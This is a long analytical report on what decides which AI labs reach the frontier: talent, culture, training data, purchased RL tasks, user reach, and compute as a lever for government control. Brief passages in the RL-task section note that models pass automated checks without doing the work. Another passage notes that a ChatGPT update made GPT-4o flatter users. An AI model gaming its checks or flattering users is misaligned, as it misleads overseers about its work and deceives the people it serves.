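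A shortage of chips probably doesn't explain SSI's silence. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that AI was returning to an age of research. He also argued that SSI's research compute was closer to the big labs' than the totals suggest, because the big labs use much of theirs to serve customers. SSI got access to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips in July 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform*, 2026). So far, SSI is evidence only of what investors will pay for a famous researcher.

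Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines in February 2025 with several OpenAI colleagues and raised $2 billion in its first round. The company released its first general model, Inkling, in July 2026. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time. Artificial Analysis rated it the best open-weight model from an American lab in *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026).

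Thinking Machines said Inkling wasn't the strongest model available. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company is betting that customers want a model they can adapt cheaply. Its team, which included several of OpenAI's former leaders, trained Inkling partly on data from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot. Raschka compared Inkling with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 using published results. Inkling did better on following instructions and factual recall, but GLM-5.2 led by 8 points on a software engineering test and by 19 on a test of working in a computer terminal. The labs ran some of these tests differently, but that is unlikely to explain a 19-point gap.

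Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, who had worked on AlphaGo, left DeepMind in early 2024 to start Reflection, which at first made coding agents. In October 2025 they turned it into an American alternative to DeepSeek. FutureSearch reports that it has raised about $4.6 billion and grown from roughly 60 people to 230 in a year. Since July 2026 it has paid SpaceX $150 million a month for chips at Colossus 2, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026), so the total it has raised would cover about 30 months of these payments.

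Its first open-weight model, Beam, came out on 16 October. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of reinforcement learning on 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If every chip ran throughout, and each was equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, the training used roughly 18 million H100-hours, or six times the chip time of DeepSeek-V3's entire final training run. The company says Beam has "frontier level reasoning", but its results on outside tests contradict this.

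The table gives scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Only scores in the same column are comparable, because Artificial Analysis keeps making the index harder. Inkling scored 41 in July, 25 in October and 13 in late November, although it had not changed. The leaders' November score is approximate because published figures vary with the effort setting.

| Model | Lab | October 2026 (version 4.3.2) | Late November 2026 (version 5) |
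|---|---|---|---|
| Leading closed models | mainly Anthropic and OpenAI | 54–58 | about 57–62 |
| Best open-weight model listed | Xiaomi, then Moonshot | 46 | 46–47 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | not yet released | 31 |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection | about 30 | 18 |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | 25 | 13 |
| no model | SSI | none | none |

The November scores for Beam and the open-weight leader come from FutureSearch, and the others come from Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines*. The best model from the three start-ups scores about half as high as the leaders and 15 points below Moonshot's.

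It is early to call this a failure. Anthropic needed about three years to match GPT-4. Thinking Machines is less than two years old, and its November model scored 18 points higher than its July model on the same version of the index. Reflection got its Colossus chips only in June and is training a larger model.

Still, there is little evidence for the strong version of the talent explanation, that a handful of star researchers can recreate the frontier wherever they go. DeepSeek was only months behind OpenAI less than two years after it began, with a staff of mostly recent graduates. Either fame is a bad guide to skill, or the necessary skill belongs to a team that has trained several models together.

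Investors have funded more start-ups of this kind. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, raised $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence in April 2026, and AMI Labs, which is pursuing an alternative to language models, raised $1.03 billion. As of October, FutureSearch had found no public model from either company.

### Three start-ups that larger companies absorbed

An earlier group of talent-led start-ups ended in licence-and-hire deals. In these, a larger company pays to license the start-up's technology and hires its founders and many of its staff, but the start-up continues to exist. The sums below are press estimates.

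| Start-up | Founders | Raised | Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of DeepMind, and two others | about $1.5 billion | Microsoft, March 2024, about $650 million |
| Adept | David Luan, a former OpenAI vice-president, and two authors of the Transformer paper | about $415 million | Amazon, June 2024, about $330 million |
| Character.AI | Noam Shazeer, another Transformer author, and Daniel De Freitas, both from Google | about $190 million | Google, August 2024, about $2.7 billion |

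Inflection had enough chips and money but too few paying customers. It said its last model came close to GPT-4 with 40% of the training compute, which, if true, means it also had talent.

Adept ran short of capital. It wanted to build AI agents on top of its own large models, and it said at the time of the deal that continuing to build both would have meant devoting much of its attention to fundraising. Adept raised less in total than Anthropic spent on compute in 2023 alone.

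Character.AI had around 20 million users a month, and in June 2024 it reported handling about a fifth as many queries as Google Search. Few of those users paid, so growth made the company's compute bill harder to cover. After Google hired the founders, Character.AI relied more on models that other companies had trained.

At least two of the three labs had problems with compute because their revenue was too small to keep up with costs that were multiplying every year. OpenAI and Anthropic faced the same costs but had either a rich partner or paying customers in time.

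The deals also put the founders inside companies with almost unlimited chips and money, which helps test how much talent matters. Google made Shazeer one of the technical leaders of Gemini, which took the ECI record twice in 2025. Microsoft and Amazon have never held it. If top researchers were all these companies lacked, all three should have jumped forward. Only Google did, and it had already drawn level with the frontier in May 2024, three months before Shazeer came back.

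### Who stays and who leaves

OpenAI is the best case for studying what happens to a lab when its leading people leave. Of its eleven founders, only Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Wojciech Zaremba remained by the end of 2024. Sutskever had left, and John Schulman had gone to Anthropic. Murati had also resigned as chief technology officer. OpenAI held the capability record for most of the next year and a half.

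That counts against the idea that frontier capability moves with particular people. However, the damage might take a year or two to appear, because a lab that loses its best people still has their code, their half-finished models and the colleagues they trained. Consistent with that, Anthropic took the record in June 2026, about two years after the main departures began. But OpenAI was level with it again by November, which does not fit a slow decline.

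A new lab like Thinking Machines is more fragile when people leave because it has no earlier models to rely on. One of its co-founders left for Meta in 2025, and two more, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

The most quoted figures on retention come from a 2025 report by SignalFire, a venture capital firm. It estimated that 80% of staff were still at Anthropic after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. There is reason to be cautious about these estimates, because SignalFire uses its data to find people and companies to invest in, and the online profiles it relies on lag behind real job changes. The figures also count researchers and salespeople together.

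Even if the retention ranking is accurate, it is a weak guide to which lab leads. In June 2025 OpenAI had the best model but the third-best retention. A year later the lab with the best retention led, which fits the theory better, but by then Google, second on retention, had fallen back. Causation can also run the other way, because staff have a good reason to stay at a company whose shares are rising fast.

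### Where AI workers move

Academic data covers far more people, though it can't single out the frontier labs. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) started from about 535 million employment records in 58 countries. They mapped workers' moves between firms for each year from 2010 to 2022, separately for the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. They classed a job as AI-related if its title or description matched a list of keywords, and a move as an AI move if the worker was leaving such a job.

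The top tenth of firms made 55.8% of AI hires in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. For other jobs, the top tenth's share stayed near 83%, so AI hiring moved closer to the level of concentration in the rest of the labour market.

Part of the reason is that firms with more past hires attract more new ones. The researchers modelled this pull as a firm's accumulated hires raised to a power α. If α is 1, a firm with ten times the past hires attracts ten times as many recruits. They estimate α at 1.046 for AI workers in the United States, which gives 11.1 times as many, and 0.965 for other workers, which gives 9.2. The difference is small, but it compounds. In Southeast Asia, the estimate for AI workers is 1.239, or about 17 times as many.

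Yet the set of central firms kept changing. Li and colleagues ranked firms by PageRank, which scores a firm highly if many workers move to it, especially from other high-scoring firms. They called the top tenth the core.

| Market | Core firms that stayed from one year to the next, AI moves | The same, other moves |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72.6% | 90.5% |
| Europe | 66.9% | 91.0% |
| Southeast Asia | 32.0% | 79.8% |

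If the American rates held steady and no firm returned, half the firms in the AI core would leave it in a little over two years, compared with about seven years for other work. Some of this turnover is probably noise, because AI job moves are much rarer than other job moves, and a few hires can push a firm above or below the cut-off.

This is consistent with the history of the frontier, where a few labs attract most of the resources but the leading labs change, though it doesn't explain that history. The records stop in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. The American top ten for that year includes JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors, whose AI staff mostly do work very different from training language models. Whether a move counts depends on the job the worker leaves, so the method misses a physicist who takes a first AI job, a common route into the frontier labs.

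The study also measures market value, not model quality. Among firms with similar assets and numbers of AI workers, one that was a standard deviation higher on the PageRank measure had an enterprise value (roughly, the price of buying the whole company and its debts) about 2.3% higher the next year. Firms that rose sharply in the network gained value relative to similar firms that didn't. But OpenAI and Anthropic had no share price in those years, and investors may simply pay more for a company that hires AI researchers, as they did for SSI.

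### What researchers say they are short of

In 2023 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *The Main Resource is the Human*, a survey of more than 400 AI researchers by Micah Musser and colleagues. Most respondents didn't see compute as their main constraint and ranked talent above it. Those who already used a lot of compute worried about it more.

The survey is now mostly of historical interest because it sampled the field at large, in which very few people train frontier models, and came before the enormous spending of 2024 to 2026. One more good researcher probably was worth more than a few more chips to an academic group with a modest budget, but that is little evidence about what a lab with a thousand researchers and a million chips should add next.

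Later testimony comes from individuals, so it is less representative but closer to the work. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Lin Junyang, formerly of Alibaba, both complained about chips. Nathan Lambert, who worked on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, calls compute "the largest determining factor of success" in *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, published in his newsletter Interconnects. He says the second bottleneck is people willing to keep grinding on training data.

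He backs this up with numbers from Tülu 3, a project to improve Meta's Llama 3.1 models with further training. More than 20 people worked on it for about four months in 2024, using between 100 and 600 GPUs at a time, and tested about 1,000 versions. They ran roughly 80% of the experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters, 19% on one with 70 billion and a few on the largest, with 405 billion. Results from the small models carried over very well to larger ones.

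That suggests good researchers can partly make up for a compute shortage in the later stages of training, though it is little evidence about pre-training. Lambert also warns companies with fewer than 500 H100s against trying to reach the state of the art, except in the smallest models.

### How training teams succeed and fail

The same article gives the most detailed public account of what makes a good research culture. Lambert drew on his own projects and on off-the-record conversations with leaders at frontier labs. His central claim is that the people training a model are the first to learn what it can be made to do, and managers have to learn it from them. Managers can move people and chips between projects, but the process breaks down if they insist on a technical choice that experiments don't support, or hold back a release until it meets targets they invented.

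Labs do pre-training runs only a few times a year, and a small group has to make the final decisions about the model's design and data. Adding people to that group doesn't help. Collecting data and building tests are easier to divide, so a company can grow quickly while its core team stays small.

Several of the failures he describes come from office politics. Managers insist on including something from every colleague in the final model, or teams push their way into the most prestigious project. Other labs train too many models for each real improvement, or chase a single benchmark. A company with these problems can do plenty of good research and still fail to combine it into one strong model.

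A lab ships one main model, and every design choice affects the others, so a bad decision can plausibly spoil work that was good on its own. Disagreements can also cause delays. If a lab does two large training runs a year and an important improvement misses one because two teams are arguing over it, the improvement waits six months, which is as long as most of the gaps between the leading American labs.

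Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped build OpenAI's coding tool Codex, published his recollections in July 2025 after a year at the company, during which it grew from about 1,000 to 3,000 people. He described bottom-up research with little roadmap, in which small teams formed around promising ideas. Codex went from first code to launch in seven weeks. He also described duplicated code and a good deal of chaos, and wrote that nearly every cost seemed negligible next to that of GPUs.

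Liang has said that anyone at DeepSeek with an idea could use the training cluster without asking for approval, and that the company let people divide the work among themselves. This is close to Lambert's ideal, and DeepSeek has far fewer chips than OpenAI.

Researchers who left unhappy give less favorable accounts. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had struggled to get compute. According to press reports, Tijmen Blankevoort, a researcher leaving Meta in July 2025, complained in an internal essay about fear of dismissal and said that few colleagues seemed to know their mission.

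Leike's complaint illustrates that how a lab allocates chips is part of its culture. But OpenAI was at the frontier when he left, so a lab can treat some of its researchers badly and still build the best models. Complaints like his therefore don't show on their own that a lab is falling behind.

### Why culture is a weak explanation

Most descriptions of a winning culture were written after the win. Blankevoort's essay circulated three months after Llama 4 flopped. A year earlier, when Llama 3.1 came within a point of the record, an observer could have praised Meta for its academic freedom and for publishing its models. Observers also describe the same trait differently depending on results, so a company without a roadmap is called agile while it leads and chaotic once it trails.

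Lambert comes closer than most to a prediction. In March 2025, a few weeks before Llama 4, he wrote that Meta still seemed to be searching for the right culture. But his evidence was the long wait between Meta's releases, so he was partly inferring the culture from the results. He listed Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google's Gemini team as having the right culture. Anthropic and OpenAI now lead, DeepSeek has stayed around half a year behind, and Google has moved up and down. xAI wasn't on his list, but it came within a point of the record in July 2025 under a chief executive who directed much of the work himself.

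Some of his rules don't fit the leaders well either. He advises labs to make fewer models, but OpenAI shares first place on the ECI, and Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* lists OpenAI models named Luna, Terra, Sol and Astra, all numbered between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2. A defender could reasonably answer that these are sizes of one design, but a rule that can be reinterpreted this easily can't be tested.

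Insiders also have reasons to praise or blame their labs. Current staff have reason to praise because they own shares and want to recruit. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Someone who has left to start a rival benefits from describing the old lab as stuck. Off-the-record sources, like Lambert's, can speak more freely, but readers can't check who they were.

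Culture may still matter. The best single case for it is OpenAI's early bet on scale, because the bet came before the results. But an account published after the fact by someone with a stake should count for very little as evidence.

### What an advance prediction would need

A fair test would start with a written rating of each lab's culture, made before the outcome is known and based on something other than past benchmark scores. Some of Lambert's criteria would work. An outsider could measure how many people make the final decisions on a pre-training run, how long a new method takes to reach a released model, and how often managers overrule experiments. Only the labs could supply data on the last of these, and they would have to give it to a neutral researcher.

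The rater would then need to say how the culture should affect the part of a lab's capability that its compute doesn't predict. For example, the rater could predict whether, a year from now, the lab will be more or fewer months behind on the ECI than in compute. Predicting only that good labs will do well isn't enough, because good labs also tend to have more chips.

The end of 2024 would have been an excellent starting date for a test of forecasts, because Anthropic, Meta's lab and xAI had about equal compute. A forecast made then that correctly ranked the three a year later would have been real evidence, though a random guess would be right one time in six. Correctly predicting which of two similarly equipped labs would be ahead five times in a row would happen by luck only about 3% of the time.

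Forecasters already do something like this for whole companies. On 6 August 2026, FutureSearch (2026) asked when each of several new labs would first have a frontier model, and fixed the test in advance. A lab passes if it has a model in the top five of the Artificial Analysis index. An unreleased model counts if it is described as frontier class both in credible reporting and by at least one independent expert.

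FutureSearch's median forecast for the release of Reflection's first flagship was 25 January 2027, with a range from mid-October 2026 to October 2027. Reflection released Beam on 16 October, at the start of that range. FutureSearch gives Reflection a 5% chance of ever having the top open-weight model before 2028. Its estimates of when Reflection will reach the frontier are much less settled, with a median of October 2031 in one forecast and June 2034 in another.

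These forecasts are useful because they can be proved wrong, but each combines the effects of money, chips, founders and culture in a single date. To isolate the effect of culture, a forecaster would have to publish two forecasts for each lab, one based only on compute and budget and one that also uses the culture rating, and then see which came closer.

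## Data and distribution

OpenAI and Anthropic started without the data or users that Google, Meta and Microsoft had, but one or the other held the ECI record on 1,209 of the 1,248 days between GPT-4's release and mid-August 2026. Many people had expected the larger companies' advantages to decide who built the best models.

### Web text

A model gets most of its general knowledge from pre-training on web pages, books and code. Much of this text is free to download. The nonprofit Common Crawl publishes an archive of web pages, and a filtered version made up 60% of the mix OpenAI used for GPT-3. In 2024 the company Hugging Face released FineWeb, a cleaned collection of about 15 trillion tokens. Meta pre-trained Llama 3.1 405B on about that much text, and so did DeepSeek with V3. V3 scored higher and took far fewer chip-hours to train, so the difference can't have come from the amount of text.

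Text that isn't free is often for sale. Reddit licensed its discussions to Google in February 2024 and to OpenAI three months later.

Choosing and cleaning training text matters, and Epoch AI attributes much of the recent improvement in efficiency to better training data. But a lab can be skilled at this without owning any data that its rivals lack.

### YouTube, X and Facebook

Meta's Llama models allow a rough comparison of results before and after the company added user data. Meta said in April 2024 that Llama 3's training data contained no Meta user data, and it listed only publicly available sources for Llama 3.1, which came within a point of the record that July. For Llama 4, Meta added public posts from Facebook and Instagram and people's conversations with its assistant, and the model did poorly. Llama 4 had other problems, including an inefficient training recipe, so the added data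 may not have hurt it, but it didn't prevent the poor result.

xAI had X, the social network. By an old company figure, people publish about 500 million posts a day there. At 30 tokens each, that is more than 5 trillion tokens a year, or about a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. Grok 4 did come within a point of the record in July 2025, and X's posts may have helped, especially with current events. They couldn't do much for Grok's weakness, which was coding. SpaceX later bought Cursor, whose users are programmers.

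Google confirmed to CNBC in 2025 that it trains models on part of YouTube's library. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had also used YouTube, transcribing more than a million hours of videos to train GPT-4. At 150 words a minute, a million hours comes to 9 billion words, or roughly 12 billion tokens, which is less than a thousandth of a 15-trillion-token training set. YouTube's full library is far larger and probably helps Google's video generators, but the ECI doesn't measure those. Google has held the ECI record only briefly.

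None of these three companies has turned its private data into a lasting lead in general capability. This evidence covers only outcomes, though, and any of them might have done worse without the data.

### What an RL task contains

The newer kind of data, reinforcement learning tasks, teaches a model to complete whole jobs. Each task has an instruction, a setting in which the model can act, and an automatic check. Barber and Denain, who collected views from 18 people at labs and task-making start-ups for Epoch AI's newsletter, give the example of a software project with a bug. The setting is a copy of the project with tools for reading and editing the files, and the check runs tests that fail until the model fixes the bug. Other settings imitate a spreadsheet program, a travel site or a financial data terminal.

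The model tries each task many times, and training reinforces whatever the successful attempts did. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the model learns nothing. Buyers therefore want a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. With a true pass rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success is about 73% in 64 attempts and 92% in 128. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes it around 70% of the time, so the supply of useful tasks shrinks as the model improves.

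The check is the hardest part to get right. Models find ways to pass without doing the work, such as looking up the solution or reading a later version of the project where the bug is already fixed. Mathematics and code suit this training because a program can check the answer, and SemiAnalysis notes that OpenAI's o1 improved most in such fields. Office work usually has to be graded with a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or another model applies.

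Experts write many of the office tasks. OpenAI's benchmark GDPval, which works much like a set of training tasks, has more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, and SemiAnalysis says the experts who helped create them averaged 14 years' experience. But Kan and colleagues find most of the tasks unnatural. One gives more than 1,000 words of instructions for making a travel schedule, whereas the hard part of the real job would be finding those details in emails and on websites.

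Screen recordings of real work can fix this, which is why Meta began recording its employees' screens, keystrokes and mouse movements. After complaints, it strengthened privacy protections and let staff pause the tracker for 30 minutes. A company with tens of thousands of office workers can collect data this way that a start-up can't easily match.

### What the tasks cost and who buys them

Most of these prices come from Barber and Denain's interviews, and the $5,000 figure comes from Kan and colleagues.

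| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Typical task | $200–$2,000 |
| Decent coding task for a frontier lab, July 2026 | $5,000 or more |
| Unusually complex software task | up to $20,000, rarely |
| Simple replica of a website | about $20,000 |
| Faithful replica of a product like Slack | about $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price |

Labor accounts for much of the cost. Mechanize, a start-up that makes coding tasks, expects engineers paid more than $400,000 a year to produce one good task a week, which works out to roughly $8,000 of salary per task.

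Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that such prices make sense because training on a task is also expensive. If the model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, one training run costs $480 per task. Five runs cost $2,400, which a badly made task would waste. Mechanize has an obvious interest in this argument, and $15 is closer to what customers pay than to what a lab spends. Anthropic's cost of serving customers was about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. At that ratio, the $2,400 falls to about $360, though a lab short of chips also gives up the sales it could have made by using those chips to serve customers.

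Anthropic appears to be the largest buyer, at least of coding tasks. The Information reported in September 2025 that the company had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Kan and colleagues call it "by far" the most aggressive lab in buying coding data from start-ups. A billion dollars would buy 200,000 tasks at $5,000 each, yet it is only around a twentieth of Anthropic's recent yearly spending on compute.

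The suppliers have grown quickly. Mercor, Surge and Handshake each had annualized revenue above $1 billion by July 2026, and several younger companies were near $100 million. Mercor logged 2,517,000 expert hours in the second quarter, equivalent to about 4,800 full-time workers. At its average pay of just over $100 an hour, that is at least $250 million in wages.

Meta instead assigned about 3,000 of its own engineers to the job, including 70% of its new graduates. Working full time, they would put in about 1.6 million hours a quarter, more than 60% of Mercor's total. Kan and colleagues think the average quality is probably higher than Mercor's, but many of the engineers did not want the work and may not write good tasks as a result. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) describes open revolt in a unit of 6,500 people and reports that even the chief technology officer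 called the reorganisation "atrocious". In *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?*, Orosz (2026) accuses the company's leaders of demolishing a successful engineering culture.

### Did bought tasks make Anthropic good at coding?

Kan and colleagues say that the tasks Anthropic bought are one important reason its models are so good at coding. The mechanism is sound. Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), also of SemiAnalysis, attribute a major part of Claude Opus 4.8's scores on two coding benchmarks to reinforcement learning. But that covers the whole training method, including the compute and the tasks that Anthropic's own engineers have been writing for more than a year, so it doesn't show how much the purchased tasks contributed.

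The pattern of skills fits the private-data explanation better. If private data explains a lab's lead, the lab should be strongest in the areas that data covers. In the autumn of 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 was three ECI points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on software engineering and behind it on mathematics. Three points is about two and a half months of progress, so even if the data purchases explain the entire gap, they gave Anthropic a fairly short lead. The gap is also close to the margin of error.

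Heavy buying of RL tasks may have preserved Anthropic's advantage in coding, but it probably didn't create it. Programmers already liked Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024, before o1 set off the rush for RL tasks and more than a year before the reported billion-dollar plan.

Muse Wonder's results look encouraging, but we can't tell how much Meta's 3,000 engineers contributed, because Meta also used a larger base model. The engineers started writing tasks in late May 2026, and Muse Wonder came out in October. Its stronger version scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis index, two points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and three ahead of GPT-6 Astra (Chen 2026, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*). In August, Meta had been seven points behind the leader on an earlier version of the index.

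A rival can buy most of what Anthropic bought. Suppliers often sell the same tasks to several labs, and exclusive rights cost four to five times as much, presumably because the supplier gives up those other sales. To get the tasks, a lab therefore mainly needs capital, and not an enormous amount by 2026 standards. Good judgement about tasks is harder to buy. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts was fairly easy, but that managing them and checking their work was the bottleneck. Labs are also bringing more of the work in-house, partly to hide their training priorities, which would make such data more private over time.

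### Audiences and results

Companies count their users differently, so the table gives each company's own figure next to an outside estimate that applies one method to every app. Most of these figures come from The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, which took the outside estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower. The last column repeats the ECI lags from the first section.

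| Assistant | Company's own count | Outside estimate of monthly users, May 2026 | Developer's months behind the record, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion weekly, September 2026 | 1.1 billion | 1 |
| Gemini | 1 billion monthly, August 2026 | 662 million | 5 |
| Meta AI | 1 billion monthly, May 2025 | no estimate | 6 |
| Copilot | 20 million paid, July 2026 | no estimate | no model near the record |
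| Grok | 117 million monthly, March 2026 | no estimate | 5 |
| Claude | not published | 245 million | 0 |

The Copilot figure is the least certain. MediaPost's *Microsoft Cloud Services Surpass $100B* (2026) reported that Copilot "grew 20 million paid users last quarter", which could be a total or an increase. In October, Microsoft gave no new total but said that daily users had grown more than fivefold in a year, according to Millward's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (2026).

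Estimates of market share vary even more. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) covers website and app sessions in September, but only on six services, leaving out Meta AI and Copilot. Advisor Perspectives' *Forget Grok. Musk's AI Edge Is Infrastructure, Not Software* gives ChatGPT 65% of web traffic in the spring, Gemini 22% and Grok 3%. Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) reports that, by another measure, ChatGPT had fallen below 50% by June. ChatGPT leads on all of these measures, but whether it has "most of the market" depends on what is counted.

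Putting an AI assistant into products people already use helps a company gain users quickly. Meta put its assistant inside WhatsApp, Instagram and its other apps, which 3.64 billion people use every day (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Meta AI reached a billion monthly users in 20 months, less than half the time ChatGPT took to reach a billion weekly users. Google put Gemini into Android, Chrome, Search and its office software.

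People who arrive this way seem to use the assistant less. ChatGPT had 61 billion sessions in September, or about 50 for each of its weekly users. Each rival had less than a tenth of the 76 billion sessions across six services, so Gemini had fewer than 7.6 billion, or under 8 for each of the billion monthly users Google claims. The real gap is probably somewhat smaller, because the session count may miss Gemini's use inside other Google products and ChatGPT has more monthly users than weekly ones.

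Gemini has gained users while Google has fallen further behind in capability. SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reports that the app grew from 650 million monthly users in October 2025 to a billion in August 2026. Between December and August, Google went from two months behind the ECI record to five. A company can also distribute AI widely without building the best model itself. Microsoft's Copilot reaches office workers around the world, and 90% of its queries now use a mode that picks among several AI models for each task.

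Anthropic reached the frontier before it had a large audience. It had no phone operating system, search engine or social network, but it matched GPT-4 in early 2024. The analytics firm Similarweb estimates that its app's audience grew from 9 million to 157 million monthly users in the year to August 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, reports that almost three quarters of the website's traffic came directly, rather than through search, links or advertising. Anthropic's case suggests that a good model can attract an audience, and that a lab can reach the frontier without having one first.

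### Users as a source of money

The better argument for distribution is that it pays for compute, and OpenAI's history supports this. Its revenue was a reported $28 million in 2022 (You and Bye), and in 2023 ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised it to an annual rate of $1 billion. GPT-3 had been available to developers since 2020 but had earned far less. An easy-to-use product that anyone could open in a browser evidently mattered, although GPT-4 was also a much better model than GPT-3.

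The number of users is still a poor guide to revenue, and free users cost money to serve. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's revenue was roughly $36 a year for each of its monthly users, which Sensor Tower estimated at 1.1 billion. Anthropic's was about $265 for each of its 245 million, or about $200 if its revenue is adjusted to OpenAI's accounting as OpenAI suggests. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses whose own software calls the model, and those customers barely show up in an app's user count.

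Companies can earn even more from an audience for something other than AI. Meta's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $64.6 billion, nearly all of it from advertising, which is more than OpenAI's annualized revenue. Alphabet planned to spend $195 billion to $205 billion on capital projects in 2026. Kan and colleagues projected that Meta would have more AI compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of the year, though some of it will go to choosing posts and adverts. So distribution does help the older companies get compute, and much of the evidence against their winning comes from the next step, turning that compute into good models.

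### Users as a source of training data

The other argument is that people's use of a product improves the next model, which attracts more people, and so on. The best evidence comes from narrow products. In September 2025 Cursor said its autocomplete model handled more than 400 million requests a day and was continually retrained on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Barber and Denain add that Cursor can build training tasks from its users' work. SpaceXAI worked with Cursor on Grok 4.5 and then made large gains, but it changed too much else to show that this work caused them.

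The evidence is thinner for general assistants. Frontier labs don't publish comparisons of the same model trained with and without its users' conversations. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI gave more weight to ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it later said this had helped make GPT-4o flatter its users. It withdrew the update within days. Ratings do contain useful information, but they also partly reflect what people enjoy hearing.

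User conversations do not appear to have been a decisive input, because OpenAI's lead did not grow every year despite ChatGPT's huge share of them. Anthropic matched GPT-4 in early 2024, when its policy was not to train on ordinary users' conversations. In autumn 2025, it began training on consumers' chats and coding sessions unless they opted out. Anthropic presumably thinks the data is worth having, and it took the ECI record the following June, but it had been only four months behind before the change. Microsoft's early lead among programmers with GitHub Copilot didn't give it a leading coding model either.

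Access to the most useful records may also shrink. Labs generally promise business customers that, by default, they won't train on their data, and most of Anthropic's revenue comes from business use. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*, reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicted in July that customers would increasingly choose suppliers that can prove they don't use a company's knowledge for their own benefit. Nadella has a commercial interest in this prediction because Microsoft sells that promise. If he is right, a lab that wants to train models on skilled office work will have to pay experts to write it down or record its own staff, as Meta does.

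## Computing power as a point of control

A government that wants to influence who builds frontier AI, or how carefully they build it, has to act on something the labs need. Computing power is a better candidate than data or distribution. A lab can buy training data and can reach the frontier without a large audience, but computing power is harder to do without. Many of the rules governments have written for frontier AI depend on it.

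### Five tests for a chokepoint

A chokepoint is an input or a stage of the work that labs cannot avoid and that a government can observe and restrict. Five questions help to judge a candidate:

- Can a lab reach the frontier without it?
- Can a government see who has it, and how much?
- Can its owner or a government withhold it?
- How few suppliers are there?
- How much would a restriction harm people who have nothing to do with frontier AI?

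*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is unusually easy to see, measure and withhold, and that few companies supply it. A rival can copy a dataset or a training method without taking it away from its owner, but only one customer at a time can use a chip.

Large clusters are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, before networking and cooling. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of 100 megawatts or more existed in 2023. The chip supply chain also depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print their circuits.

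A government cannot tell by looking at a data centre whether it is training a language model or choosing videos for a social network. To find out, it would need reports from the owner, which raises privacy concerns. Some data centres could also be hidden underground or inside factories.

The biggest drawback of controlling compute is the harm to others, because so many industries use the same chips. Sastry and colleagues note that China responded to the American export controls by limiting its own exports of raw materials for chipmaking. Critics also feared that the controls would push China to build its own chip industry faster, although China was working towards independence long before 2022.

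### What a limit on compute can do

The comparisons of labs suggest that nobody leads the frontier without a lot of compute, but that having it doesn't decide who wins.

A limit on compute can therefore hold a lab back by a roughly predictable time. The estimate for Chinese labs is that having a tenth of the compute puts a lab seven to ten months behind. By the same arithmetic, halving a lab's compute would delay it by only two to three months.

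A limit on chips doesn't distinguish careful labs from careless ones. Two labs could each have a million chips while only one tests its models properly before release. A government could still use chips as leverage by supplying them only to labs that accept inspections or safety tests. The quality of the tests would then matter more than the number of chips.

Governments can act at three places: where chips are made and exported, in the data centres that house them, and at the training run.

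### Chip exports in 2026

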